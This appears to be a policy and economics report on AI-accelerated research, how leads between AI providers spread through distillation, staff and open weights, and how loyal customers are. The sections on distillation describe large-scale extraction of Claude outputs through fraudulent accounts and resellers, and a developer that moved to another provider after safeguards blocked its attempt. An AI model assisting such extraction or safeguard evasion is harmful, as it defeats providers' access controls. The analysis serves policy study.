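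METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so with AI's help alone the figure would be about 1.7. If the overall figure is 1.4, it would be about 1.3 with AI's help alone. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

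Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. If Anthropic's explanation is right, the evidence of its speed-up also contains methods that rivals could copy.

In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

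Anthropic's pace can double without the frontier's pace doubling. Anthropic led Epoch's index in June 2024, but by the end of 2025 its best model was about five points behind, so METR's comparison starts from a period when Anthropic was losing ground. Anthropic regained first place in June 2026. If the frontier rose by seven points in the six months between, as its usual trend implies, Anthropic's best model rose by 12, or 1.7 times as much. AI may well have helped Anthropic catch up, but methods learned from rivals could have helped too.

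Progress has also accelerated before without much help from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its index to April 2024, when Claude still wrote hardly any of Anthropic's code. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. A new training method can therefore matter as much as the whole effect METR estimates, and other providers soon adopted the one behind reasoning models.

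### Returns to software research

Present speed-ups could be modest and still grow quickly later. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine this possibility in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They ask what would happen if AI did all the research while the number of chips stayed the same. In the usual model, software of quality A improves at the rate:

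g = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

E is research effort, c is a constant, the exponent λ is the return to effort, and β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With full automation, effort grows in proportion to A, because better software lets the same chips run more or better researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Economists usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

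The ratio r is easier to estimate than either exponent. When software improves at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must be just offsetting the growing difficulty of finding ideas. r then equals the doubling time of research effort divided by the doubling time of software. If effort doubles every nine months and software every six, r is 1.5.

Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. This is a compromise between training efficiency, which doubles every eight months, and the cost of running a model, which halves every 3.6 months. The fall in running costs also reflects cheaper chips and lower profit margins. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so r is probably above 1. The table assumes that effort doubles every nine months and shows that r is sensitive to the doubling time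 for efficiency.

| Time for software to double | Where the figure comes from | r |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | Cost of running language models | 2.5 |
| 6 months | Eth and Davidson's compromise | 1.5 |
| 8 months | Central estimate for training | 1.1 |
| 14 months | Slow end of the estimate for training | 0.6 |

Later estimates by Ho and Whitfill, which Chan and colleagues cite, put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The 90 percent intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The first two include values below 1, at which full automation would speed up progress only temporarily.

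The estimates come from years when training compute was also growing fast, so some gains that researchers credit to better software may have been possible only because of the extra compute. If that is true of a third of the measured gains, an r of 1.5 would fall to 1. Ho and Whitfill also measure effort by counting the people who published in a field, which leaves out secret work and useful ideas from other fields.

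Their average value for λ, 1.40, is suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though researchers on a larger team would probably duplicate some of each other's work. If λ and β were both half as large as estimated, their ratio r would be the same, but progress would take about two years and eight months to become ten times as fast, instead of a year and a half. An r above 1 therefore implies that progress would accelerate, but not how quickly, and rivals might have time to respond.

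Other omissions could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and better tools. Eth and Davidson report that a single such improvement often helps as much in a particular field as increasing compute more than fivefold. A better model may also contribute ideas that any number of weaker models would miss.

### Would a shortage of chips stop the loop?

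The calculation above lets research effort grow without more chips. Sceptics reply that a million automated researchers would soon be queuing for the same machines to test their ideas. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let L be research labour and K the compute for experiments, both equal to 1 at the start. If they are equally important, research output is:

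R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). When it is below 1, extra labour soon becomes almost useless without more chips. When it is above 1, enough labour can largely make up for a shortage of chips. At 1, the formula becomes the square-root rule from the example of the fully automated coders. The table shows research output as labour grows with the number of chips fixed.

| Elasticity | Twice the labour | Four times | 100 times |
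|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 2.25 | 30 |

The results differ so little with twice the labour that ordinary data could hardly separate them, but with 100 times the labour they range from research that is twice as fast to research that is 30 times as fast. We can therefore infer little from today's modest speed-ups about what full automation would do.

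The disagreement between Redwood Research and Anthropic over a fivefold or 40-fold rise in productivity is largely about the same thing. If progress depends only on research output, this formula implies that quadrupling labour doubles progress when the elasticity is 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, adding labour brings progress close to double but never all the way.

How much AI speeds up the next model depends on how large a useful experiment has to be, according to 2025 work by Whitfill and Wu that Chan and colleagues cite. Suppose a provider has 100 units of compute for research and tests each idea at 1 percent of the size of its largest training run. If that run takes 100 units, the provider can test 100 ideas. If the run grows to 400 units, each test takes four units and the provider can test only 25. The limited data suggest that software alone can't produce runaway progress if experiments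 have to grow in this way. If small tests stay informative, the provider can still run 100 of them, and compute limits progress much less.

The evidence is mixed on whether small tests can show how much an idea will help a large model. The transformer's advantage over an older design was several times larger at the largest scale researchers tested than at the smallest, so a small test could have badly understated its value. But developers have used scaling laws for years to predict the results of large runs from small ones, and better research might improve those predictions.

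Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. But if a provider uses the freed compute to train a larger model, and its experiments have to grow with the model, it can run no more experiments than before. Better algorithms therefore get around a limited supply of chips only if the provider can learn from experiments that are small compared with its largest model.

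A laboratory short of chips could also choose its experiments better. If a model helped it reach the same results with half as many experiments, that would be equivalent to doubling the chips available for them. This would weaken the sceptics' case without requiring labour to replace compute directly, although the laboratory would still run out of chips eventually.

In August, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run its Astra model because of early signs that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the number of chips devoted to one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but researchers offset about 85 percent of that fall by using more chips for other models. They evidently had other experiments waiting, as one would expect if chips were scarce, but OpenAI does not report how valuable those experiments were.

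Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But Anthropic's compute is growing fast, so this finding is weak evidence of how much software could improve with a fixed number of chips. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not good enough to forecast automated research. It adds that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

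### Who gains from the speed-up?

A provider's lead grows only if AI helps it more than it helps its rivals, and by enough to outweigh spillovers. On the figures used in the two-provider model, AI had to supply most of the research effort before better software favoured the leader at all. Claude leads about a quarter of the work at Anthropic, which is far below that threshold, although the two shares do not measure quite the same thing.

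The leaders' advantages over one another also look small. If two providers would each otherwise gain 14 index points a year, and AI lets one improve its models 1.7 times as fast and the other 1.5 times as fast, the first pulls ahead by about three points a year. Google gained nine points in less than two months in autumn 2026, so a single release could erase about three years of that advantage.

No outside evaluator has published an estimate like METR's for OpenAI or Google, so nobody can say whether their speed-ups are really this close. On RSI Bench, though, OpenAI's best model was only 2.3 points ahead of Anthropic's. GPT-6.2 Astra was 4.8 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about a month earlier. A month's delay in releasing a new model would therefore matter more than the difference between the two companies.

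In the same example, a provider with no AI assistance would fall about ten points further behind every year. Few competitors are in that position, since they can use open-weight models or buy tools from the leaders. However, *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* notes that Claude Fable 5 deliberately gives worse answers about building cutting-edge AI.

The cost of AI assistance may separate the leaders from smaller followers sooner than it separates the leaders from one another. OpenAI's median researcher used over $600 of inference a day in August, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Giving 1,000 researchers $600 of inference a day for 250 working days would cost $150 million a year at list prices. That is more than 40 percent of Zhipu's annualized spending on research and training compute in early 2025. A provider that runs its own models pays less than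 list price, but it still has to divert chips from training or serving customers.

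## How quickly a lead spreads to rivals

In the two-provider model, a lead grows only if the research feedback loop outpaces spillovers. The examples assumed that spillovers close a quarter or half of a gap in a year, but nobody has measured the rate. There is some evidence on what rivals learn by each route, and dates are available for a few cases in which they caught up.

### Papers, staff and proof that it can be done

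Rivals can learn how a method works from a published paper, but they still have to reproduce it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team with little public information to work from came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

To catch up, rivals sometimes only need to know that something is possible. After Roger Bannister ran the first mile in under four minutes in 1954, other runners soon did the same, and Epoch AI suggests that AI has "four minute mile" effects too. Once one provider shows that an approach works, others can drop less promising projects and move their computing power to that approach. They learn that it works on the day the model is released, and a provider can hardly sell a model without revealing this.

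Employees who change jobs can take knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. This knowledge is valuable because experiments use most of a leading provider's research compute. But people move in both directions, and the leaders pay more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for purchasing power, the American salaries are about twice as high. Job changes could therefore help the leaders as much as the followers, and there are no good figures on how much know-how they spread.

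Even a rival that fully understood a new model on release day would need perhaps three months to train its own. The frontier advances 14 index points a year, so it would move 3.5 points in that time. Followers also seem to have a lot to work out themselves, since MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

### Open weights and borrowed tools

An open-weight release gives rivals the finished model at once. They can run it, adapt it, study its design and train other models on its answers, although the weights don't include the training data or a record of failed experiments.

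American companies benefit from this route too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines trained the base of its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it on text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models, so an American start-up may find it easier to learn from a Chinese model than from an American one.

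A rival that uses the leader's coding tools speeds up its own research at once, without having to learn how the leader built them. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Alibaba used Claude to develop training environments and research new model designs. SenseTime, another Chinese company, used Claude to launch and monitor training runs.

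Uren (2026) reports in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Chinese customers can buy access to Claude from unofficial resellers at 70 to 90 percent below the official price. In the earlier example, AI assistance for 1,000 researchers cost $150 million a year at list prices. With these discounts it would cost $15 million to $45 million, though some resellers cheat by sending requests to cheaper models. The cost of AI assistance may therefore hold back smaller followers less than it would at official prices.

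### What distillation passes on

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In the original method, from 2015, the student learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to all possible answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that companies selling access to their models don't reveal enough for this. Developers instead send the teacher a large number of questions, discard the bad answers and train the student to predict the rest.

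Training on another model's answers is cheaper than paying experts to write worked solutions, and a developer can keep reusing a good answer. The practice is also common outside China. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer in a California court asked him whether xAI had trained Grok on OpenAI's models in this way.

A fairly small amount of text from a leading model can be enough to pass on some of its ability. In January 2025 DeepSeek used its reasoning model, R1, to write about 800,000 worked solutions and trained smaller models on them, according to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026). Epoch AI lists their results on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a test of advanced science.

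| Model | Parameters active at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86 percent of its teacher's score on MATH but only 36 percent on AIME, where the problems are harder. On GPQA, which has four possible answers to each question, it did little better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Worked solutions seem to teach a small model to solve familiar kinds of problems, but can't give it much broad knowledge.

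A student's performance depends on the choice of training examples as well as on its size. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 4 billion parameters that beat several larger models, some with 32 billion, on tests of mathematics, science and coding. Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a smaller, less obvious model is often a better teacher than the strongest one.

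Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, can't easily replace reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. If a student usually goes wrong at the third step of a proof, a teacher's perfect proof won't show it how to recover, but reinforcement learning rewards it when it recovers. The student has to generate these attempts itself, which accounts for most of the computation in reinforcement learning.

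Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a follower get close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The savings can be much larger for a single narrow skill. A distilled model can also overtake the model it was distilled from. According to Interconnects, a version of Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, in large part because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

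### From o1 to R1 in four months

The best-documented case of a lead spreading began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning and did not publish the training method, but rivals could see that the approach worked.

By November, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had described an early attempt to learn from o1's answers. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), they selected about 5,000 answers, translated them with another OpenAI model and trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper describing its method. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1.

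OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting o1 to reveal its hidden reasoning and training on it. But DeepSeek's paper described a version of its model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, acknowledges that this version was less efficient and "slightly wonky". The essay suggests that o1's reasoning could have saved DeepSeek time but wasn't essential.

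Microsoft AI (2026) reported a similar result for MAI-Thinking-1, which learned to reason "with no prior exposure to reasoning traces". According to the Zyphra essay, Microsoft probably could not have removed every trace, because such traces are now all over the internet. If so, old model output on the web is itself a spillover that providers cannot withdraw.

The method spread faster after R1 because DeepSeek had published it. DeepSeek released small reasoning models the same month, and several other Chinese developers soon released open models. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek as one of its reasons for moving away from them.

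But the United States widened its lead over China again after DeepSeek's success. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the Washington think tank SCSP, estimates that the gap between the two countries' best models on Epoch's index fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 when R1 came out, then grew to 9 by November 2025. Cloutier and colleagues describe this pattern as a cycle in which a leading lab jumps ahead with a new kind of model and others then work out what it did.

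### How much does distillation explain?

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. Anthropic's September report gave larger numbers and named more companies. The totals cover different periods, so the last column converts them into daily averages.

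| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These are Anthropic's own counts, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It also supports American limits on chip exports to China, and argues that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are. AsiaOne quotes an American official as saying that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered as much.

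Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are certainly enough data to matter. Lambert, who writes Interconnects, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would give Alibaba 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, used 20 billion for a similar stage of training. But volume is a poor measure of benefit. Lambert says such a dataset usually has around a million good examples, and many of Alibaba's exchanges may have been repetitive or useless.

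Sceptics argue that distillation mainly gives a model a good start, and that most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, which Chinese developers do themselves. The Zyphra essay adds that American providers spend billions of dollars on worked solutions by human experts, and that Chinese companies could hire experts too if they lost access to Claude, but that using American models is cheaper and less trouble.

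Some of the sceptics' evidence is out of date. In February, Interconnects judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to have much effect, but Anthropic's July count for DeepSeek was about 80 times as high. Chinese developers also now use American models for more than worked solutions. In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, OpenAI described a move towards pipelines that combine generated data with a form of reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, Zhipu had Claude write tasks, test solutions and grade other models' output. Lambert had argued in August that grading by another company's best model was too expensive and unreliable to help much.

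The accusers have also claimed more than the timeline supports. In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Fable 5 had become public on June 9, judging by the date that *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) gives for the model, which it calls Mythos. Export controls then interrupted access until the end of June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July (Quartz, 2026).

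Moonshot therefore had at most about five weeks, minus the interruption. MiniMax's quick switch shows that a developer can start collecting a new model's answers within a day, so Fable 5 might have influenced the last stage of Kimi K3's training, but it can't explain much of the ability of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Anthropic later reported that Moonshot had used mostly Opus, and named only Zhipu as having targeted Fable. Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence and to Kimi K3's technical innovations.

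SCSP accepts that test scores can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation. One way to compare the two positions is to estimate how far a follower would fall back without distillation. Suppose distillation cuts the compute needed to reach a given ability by two-thirds, and better methods improve efficiency sixfold a year. Losing distillation would set the follower back by about seven months. If distillation cuts the compute by only a sixth, the setback is about five weeks. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies such as Moonshot more than large ones such as ByteDance, which have their own data.

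### How GLM-5.3 caught up with a restricted model

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave only a limited group of customers access to Claude Mythos Preview. By the end of September, it was warning that Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos in hacking ability (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Cloutier and colleagues were already discussing GLM-5.3 on August 21, so if the warning referred to the preview version of Mythos, Zhipu caught up on this one skill in less than five months.

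Anthropic saw no attempts to distil any version of Mythos. Zhipu first tried Fable, a related public model, but gave up because Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results. It then collected answers from another American company's best model and used an older Claude model mainly to grade them.

Anthropic's restrictions therefore seem to have prevented direct copying but did not stop Zhipu from catching up. As long as several providers have similar models, a follower can learn from whichever one protects its model least. A provider far ahead of all the others could protect its lead much more effectively.

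### Ways to slow the spread

Providers publish less than they used to. OpenAI did not disclose the size, design, training data or methods of GPT-5.6, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Google first showed users Gemini's full reasoning, then hid it. Claude now shows a summary, which is less useful for training another model. Hiding the reasoning also keeps customers from checking how the model reached its answer.

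A provider can also restrict who uses its models. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its requests to another. Uren explains that such bans have limited effect because resellers of model access also serve Chinese students, programmers and hobbyists, and would stay in business even if no AI developer bought from them. They sell records of their customers' conversations as a sideline, and some recruit people in poor countries to pass identity checks in person.

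A stronger measure would be for providers to stop selling API access and offer their best models only through their own apps. Interconnects doubts that any leading lab will risk this, because API access is a basic part of what they sell. It would be especially expensive for Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from selling tokens.

The most complete way to protect a lead is to keep the model inside the company. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to do this more often as models learn to do AI research, since researchers are their scarcest and most valuable workers. Tom Davidson also expects this shift.

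### What a provider gives up by waiting

How long a leader should wait before releasing a model depends on how close its rivals are. Suppose rivals can copy the model four months after its release, or build an equally good one on their own five months after the leader finishes it. If the leader releases the model immediately, it has four months of sales without an equal competitor. If it waits two months, rivals match it after five months, so it has only three months of such sales, but its lead lasts a month longer and its own researchers have exclusive use of the model for two months.

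If the lost month of sales is worth $2 billion, waiting is worthwhile only if the longer lead and the head start in research are worth more. If a rival will have an equally good model after one month, waiting two months would give the rival a month as the only seller. Close competition therefore pushes providers to release their models, which exposes them to copying and helps to keep the competition close. A provider with a long lead can wait with less risk, which may make its lead longer.

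The provider also loses valuable feedback from users. Lambert writes that good questions are often harder to get than good answers. Xiaomi offered free use of one of its models, then replayed the resulting conversations through Claude to make training data. Anthropic suspects this was the purpose of the free trial. A provider that keeps its best model to itself can still collect questions through its older models, but it won't see where the new one fails when customers use it.

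Selling a model only to selected customers is a compromise. Anthropic earned some revenue from Mythos Preview this way and learned how those customers used it, apparently without exposing the model to distillation. This approach works best if a few large customers will pay enough to make up for the lost sales to everyone else.

### How far ahead are the internal models?

There is little evidence on the delay between internal and public use. In 2025 most of the researchers Transformer interviewed thought the delay was about one release. A limited group of Anthropic's customers had Mythos Preview about two months before the public got Fable 5, and Anthropic's staff must have had it for longer. On December 4 Anthropic published results for a model from August that it had still not released, which suggests a delay of at least three months. But that model could be an experiment Anthropic never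 intended to sell.

The delay between a leader's first internal use of a model and its public release adds to a follower's lag. If open-weight models are four months behind the best public ones, and the leaders use their models internally for three months before release, an open-weight developer is about seven months behind the models the leaders use in their research.

A seven-month lag would matter more if the leaders' internal models were dramatically speeding up research. In an interview with Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI doubted that people at OpenAI or Anthropic were seeing anything decisive that outsiders couldn't. Denain stressed that this was a guess, since the companies track many internal measures they don't publish.

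## Whether providers can hold customers and prices

A rival that catches up hurts a leader's profits only if customers move to it or demand a lower price for staying. Card payments show that most consumers who subscribe to an AI service stop paying within a year. Businesses spend far more, but their behaviour is harder to interpret because many buy from several providers and still give most of their work to one model.

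### How long consumers keep paying

Egan and colleagues studied US credit and debit card payments from January 2021 to April 2026, covering 174 million consumers and 114 billion transactions. The data came from the payments company Fiserv, according to *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026). The main analysis used 82 million consumers and only the months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, so that the data would probably include that person's main card.

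In April 2026, 2.9 percent of these consumers were paying OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. OpenAI's customers were 2.4 percent of all the consumers, or about five in six of those who paid for AI, and Anthropic's were 0.5 percent. Nearly all of them had plans that cost $30 a month or less.

The four companies kept between 20 and 45 percent of their customers for a year. If customers leave at a steady rate, a provider that keeps 45 percent loses about 6 percent of them each month, and the average customer pays for 16 months, or roughly $310 at $20 a month. At 20 percent, the monthly loss is about 13 percent, and the average customer pays for eight months, or roughly $160. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) contrasts this with business software, where the median company keeps 91 percent of its revenue from one year to the next. The comparison is loose, since companies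 cancel software less readily than people cancel a chatbot.

Egan and colleagues found that switching between paid services rises around major model releases, which suggests that many customers follow the better model. They also found that paying for several services at once, or multihoming, is common but has declined as the models have become more capable. A second subscription is worth less when the first can already do the same work. Some people who stop paying may return to a free version, perhaps from the same provider, instead of going to a rival, but card data can't show this.

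When AI services are free, consumers can use several at no extra cost. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Has a Loyalty Problem and Gemini Knows It* (2026) reports that consumers named ChatGPT the best AI service but also used others, and that ChatGPT's share of users worldwide had fallen to 46.4 percent by May.

*Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a paper summarised by the University of Maryland, suggests otherwise. It used app-store data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025 and found that big launches tended to coincide with growth for the whole category, with little sign that one assistant took users from another. In a fast-growing market, though, new users can mask switching between assistants. App-store data also include people who never pay, so both results may be right.

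### A taste for AI and a taste for one provider

Suppose ChatGPT's customers are much more likely than other people to pay for Claude as well. They may be enthusiasts who buy every AI product, or the two services may be complements, meaning that having one makes the other more useful. A cheaper Claude would bring ChatGPT more customers if the services are complements, but would take customers away if they are substitutes.

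Egan and colleagues separate these explanations with a model that builds on work by the economist Matthew Gentzkow. In simplified form, the value of a subscription to one person is:

value = taste for AI in general + taste for this provider + quality − cost of the price

The value of having two subscriptions is the sum of their separate values plus an extra term, Γ. The services are complements if Γ is positive and substitutes if it is negative.

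Following the same people over time helps separate taste from Γ, because an enthusiast's general taste for AI stays much the same from month to month. If that person takes up Claude after a new release and then drops ChatGPT, general enthusiasm can't be the reason, and the most likely explanation is a negative Γ.

Egan and colleagues found that people differ greatly in how much they like AI in general, but that their preferences for particular providers are comparatively weak. Customers are also very sensitive to price and treat the services as increasingly close substitutes.

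Suppose ChatGPT and Claude each cost $20 a month. A customer would pay up to $60 rather than go without a chatbot, but thinks ChatGPT is worth only $3 more than Claude. If ChatGPT's price rises above $23 while Claude's stays at $20, the customer switches to Claude. A monopolist could charge this customer $60, but OpenAI can't, because the customer values Claude almost as much as ChatGPT.

If OpenAI releases a model that makes ChatGPT worth another $15 a month to this customer, it can charge up to $38. Egan and colleagues accept this point. They conclude that consumers will capture much of the benefit of AI and that providers will have little power over prices, but only if no provider achieves a quality its rivals can't match. They point out that frontier models have so far converged, but their data end in April 2026, two months before the public could use Claude Fable 5.

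Low loyalty therefore supports the forecast of convergence only while the models stay similar. A small lead is worth little when customers switch easily, but if one provider pulled far ahead, those customers would move to it quickly and it could raise its prices.

### Businesses buy from several providers

Egan and colleagues' data leave out businesses, which supply about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI still depends mostly on consumers, who provided about 60 percent of its revenue at the start of 2026.

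Three kinds of evidence on whether businesses use more than one provider seem to disagree. In May 2025, Asoni, Farronato and colleagues surveyed business leaders for Harvard and the consulting firm Charles River Associates (*Contested Ground*, 2025). Of the 281 who answered the question about models, 80 percent said their organisation used more than one, and 38 percent said at least four. But only 0.5 percent of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, and those who did were probably unusually interested in AI.

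*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* relied on usage records from Microsoft's cloud service. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 50 percent in mid-2025. However, most of these firms gave over 90 percent of their work to a single model, so they seem to have been trying out alternatives more than dividing the work. Most closed models on the service came from OpenAI, so a firm could use several models and still have only one provider.

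The most recent figures come from Ramp, a business payments company. Its index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a firm as an adopter if it paid for an AI product that month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). In October 2026, 44.8 percent of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 56.8 percent paid for any AI at all (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). The first two figures add up to 85.4 percent, so at least 28.6 percent of the businesses, or half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both companies.

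A business with accounts at two providers can move work between them without signing a new contract, even if it normally uses only one. The second account limits what the usual provider can charge.

Large customers have the most reason to keep this option open. According to Kharazian, 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. The median firm spends about $16 per employee a month on AI, while the median firm in the top 1 percent spends $10,200. A customer that spends this much can afford to test every new model and can ask for a discount.

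### Shares of business spending

Spending has moved quickly between providers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* that Anthropic's share of business spending on programming interfaces rose from 40 to 55 percent in a year. OpenAI's rose from 27 to 31 percent, while Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent. If these estimates are roughly right, Google lost more than half of its share, so business customers can't be very tightly bound to their providers.

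Menlo Ventures also puts open-weight models at 19 percent of usage but only 4 percent of spending. By these figures, a unit of usage costs 82 percent less on an open model than on a closed one, close to the 90 percent discount in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. Most spending still goes to closed models despite the price difference, perhaps partly because benchmark scores miss differences that matter to customers and partly because customers worry about privacy or technical support.

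A provider with a large share of usage can't necessarily charge high prices. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* reports that in 2025 the effective number of model developers on OpenRouter was only about 1.25 for translation, compared with between two and about three for programming. Yet customers paid an average of just $0.17 per million input tokens for translation. Many models can translate well, so a dominant seller that raised its price could soon lose its customers.

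### How strongly do businesses respond to price?

When several companies host the same open model, their sales show how buyers respond to price when model differences play no part. On OpenRouter, a host that charged 1 percent less handled about 1.1 percent more tokens, which means the price elasticity of demand was about 1.1.

That is surprisingly low for identical models. In standard theory, a seller facing a constant elasticity e makes the most profit at this price:

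price = marginal cost × e/(e − 1)

A host facing an elasticity of 1.11 would maximize its profit by charging ten times its marginal cost. It could hardly sustain that price when more than 20 companies offer some of these models. The estimate comes from day-to-day changes, and customers probably need longer than a day to notice a cheaper host and move their work to it. Hosts also differ in speed and reliability. OpenRouter's software chooses the host for some requests, so customers' decisions don't account for all of the response to price.

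The estimate is weak evidence of how readily customers would leave Claude for GPT. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* addresses that question by examining how usage changed when new models came out. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while OpenAI's and Google's models lost little. Anthropic's customers seem to have upgraded from one Claude model to another. When Claude 4 Sonnet arrived at nearly the same price, many customers kept using Claude 3.7, though it scored lower on benchmarks.

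In the few weeks after each release, these customers were more loyal than the consumers in the card data. They were less loyal over 2025 as a whole. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of tokens on OpenRouter at some point that year.

### Old capabilities get cheap while the frontier stays expensive

The price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 1,000-fold in two years, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. But the average price OpenRouter's customers paid stayed close to $1 per million input tokens over 2025. Customers kept moving to better models, and new models came out at about the same prices as the ones they replaced.

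The table shows how both can happen if the best new model always costs $10 per million tokens and the price of any given capability falls 1,000-fold in two years.

| Capability | Price in year 0 | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model of year 0 | $10 | $0.32 | $0.01 |
| Best model of year 1 | Not available | $10 | $0.32 |
| Best model of year 2 | Not available | Not available | $10 |

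A customer who always wants the best model pays $10 every year, while one who is satisfied with the first model soon pays almost nothing. The price of a given capability falls as other companies match it and compete to sell it, but the price of the best model holds because few companies sell it at any given time.

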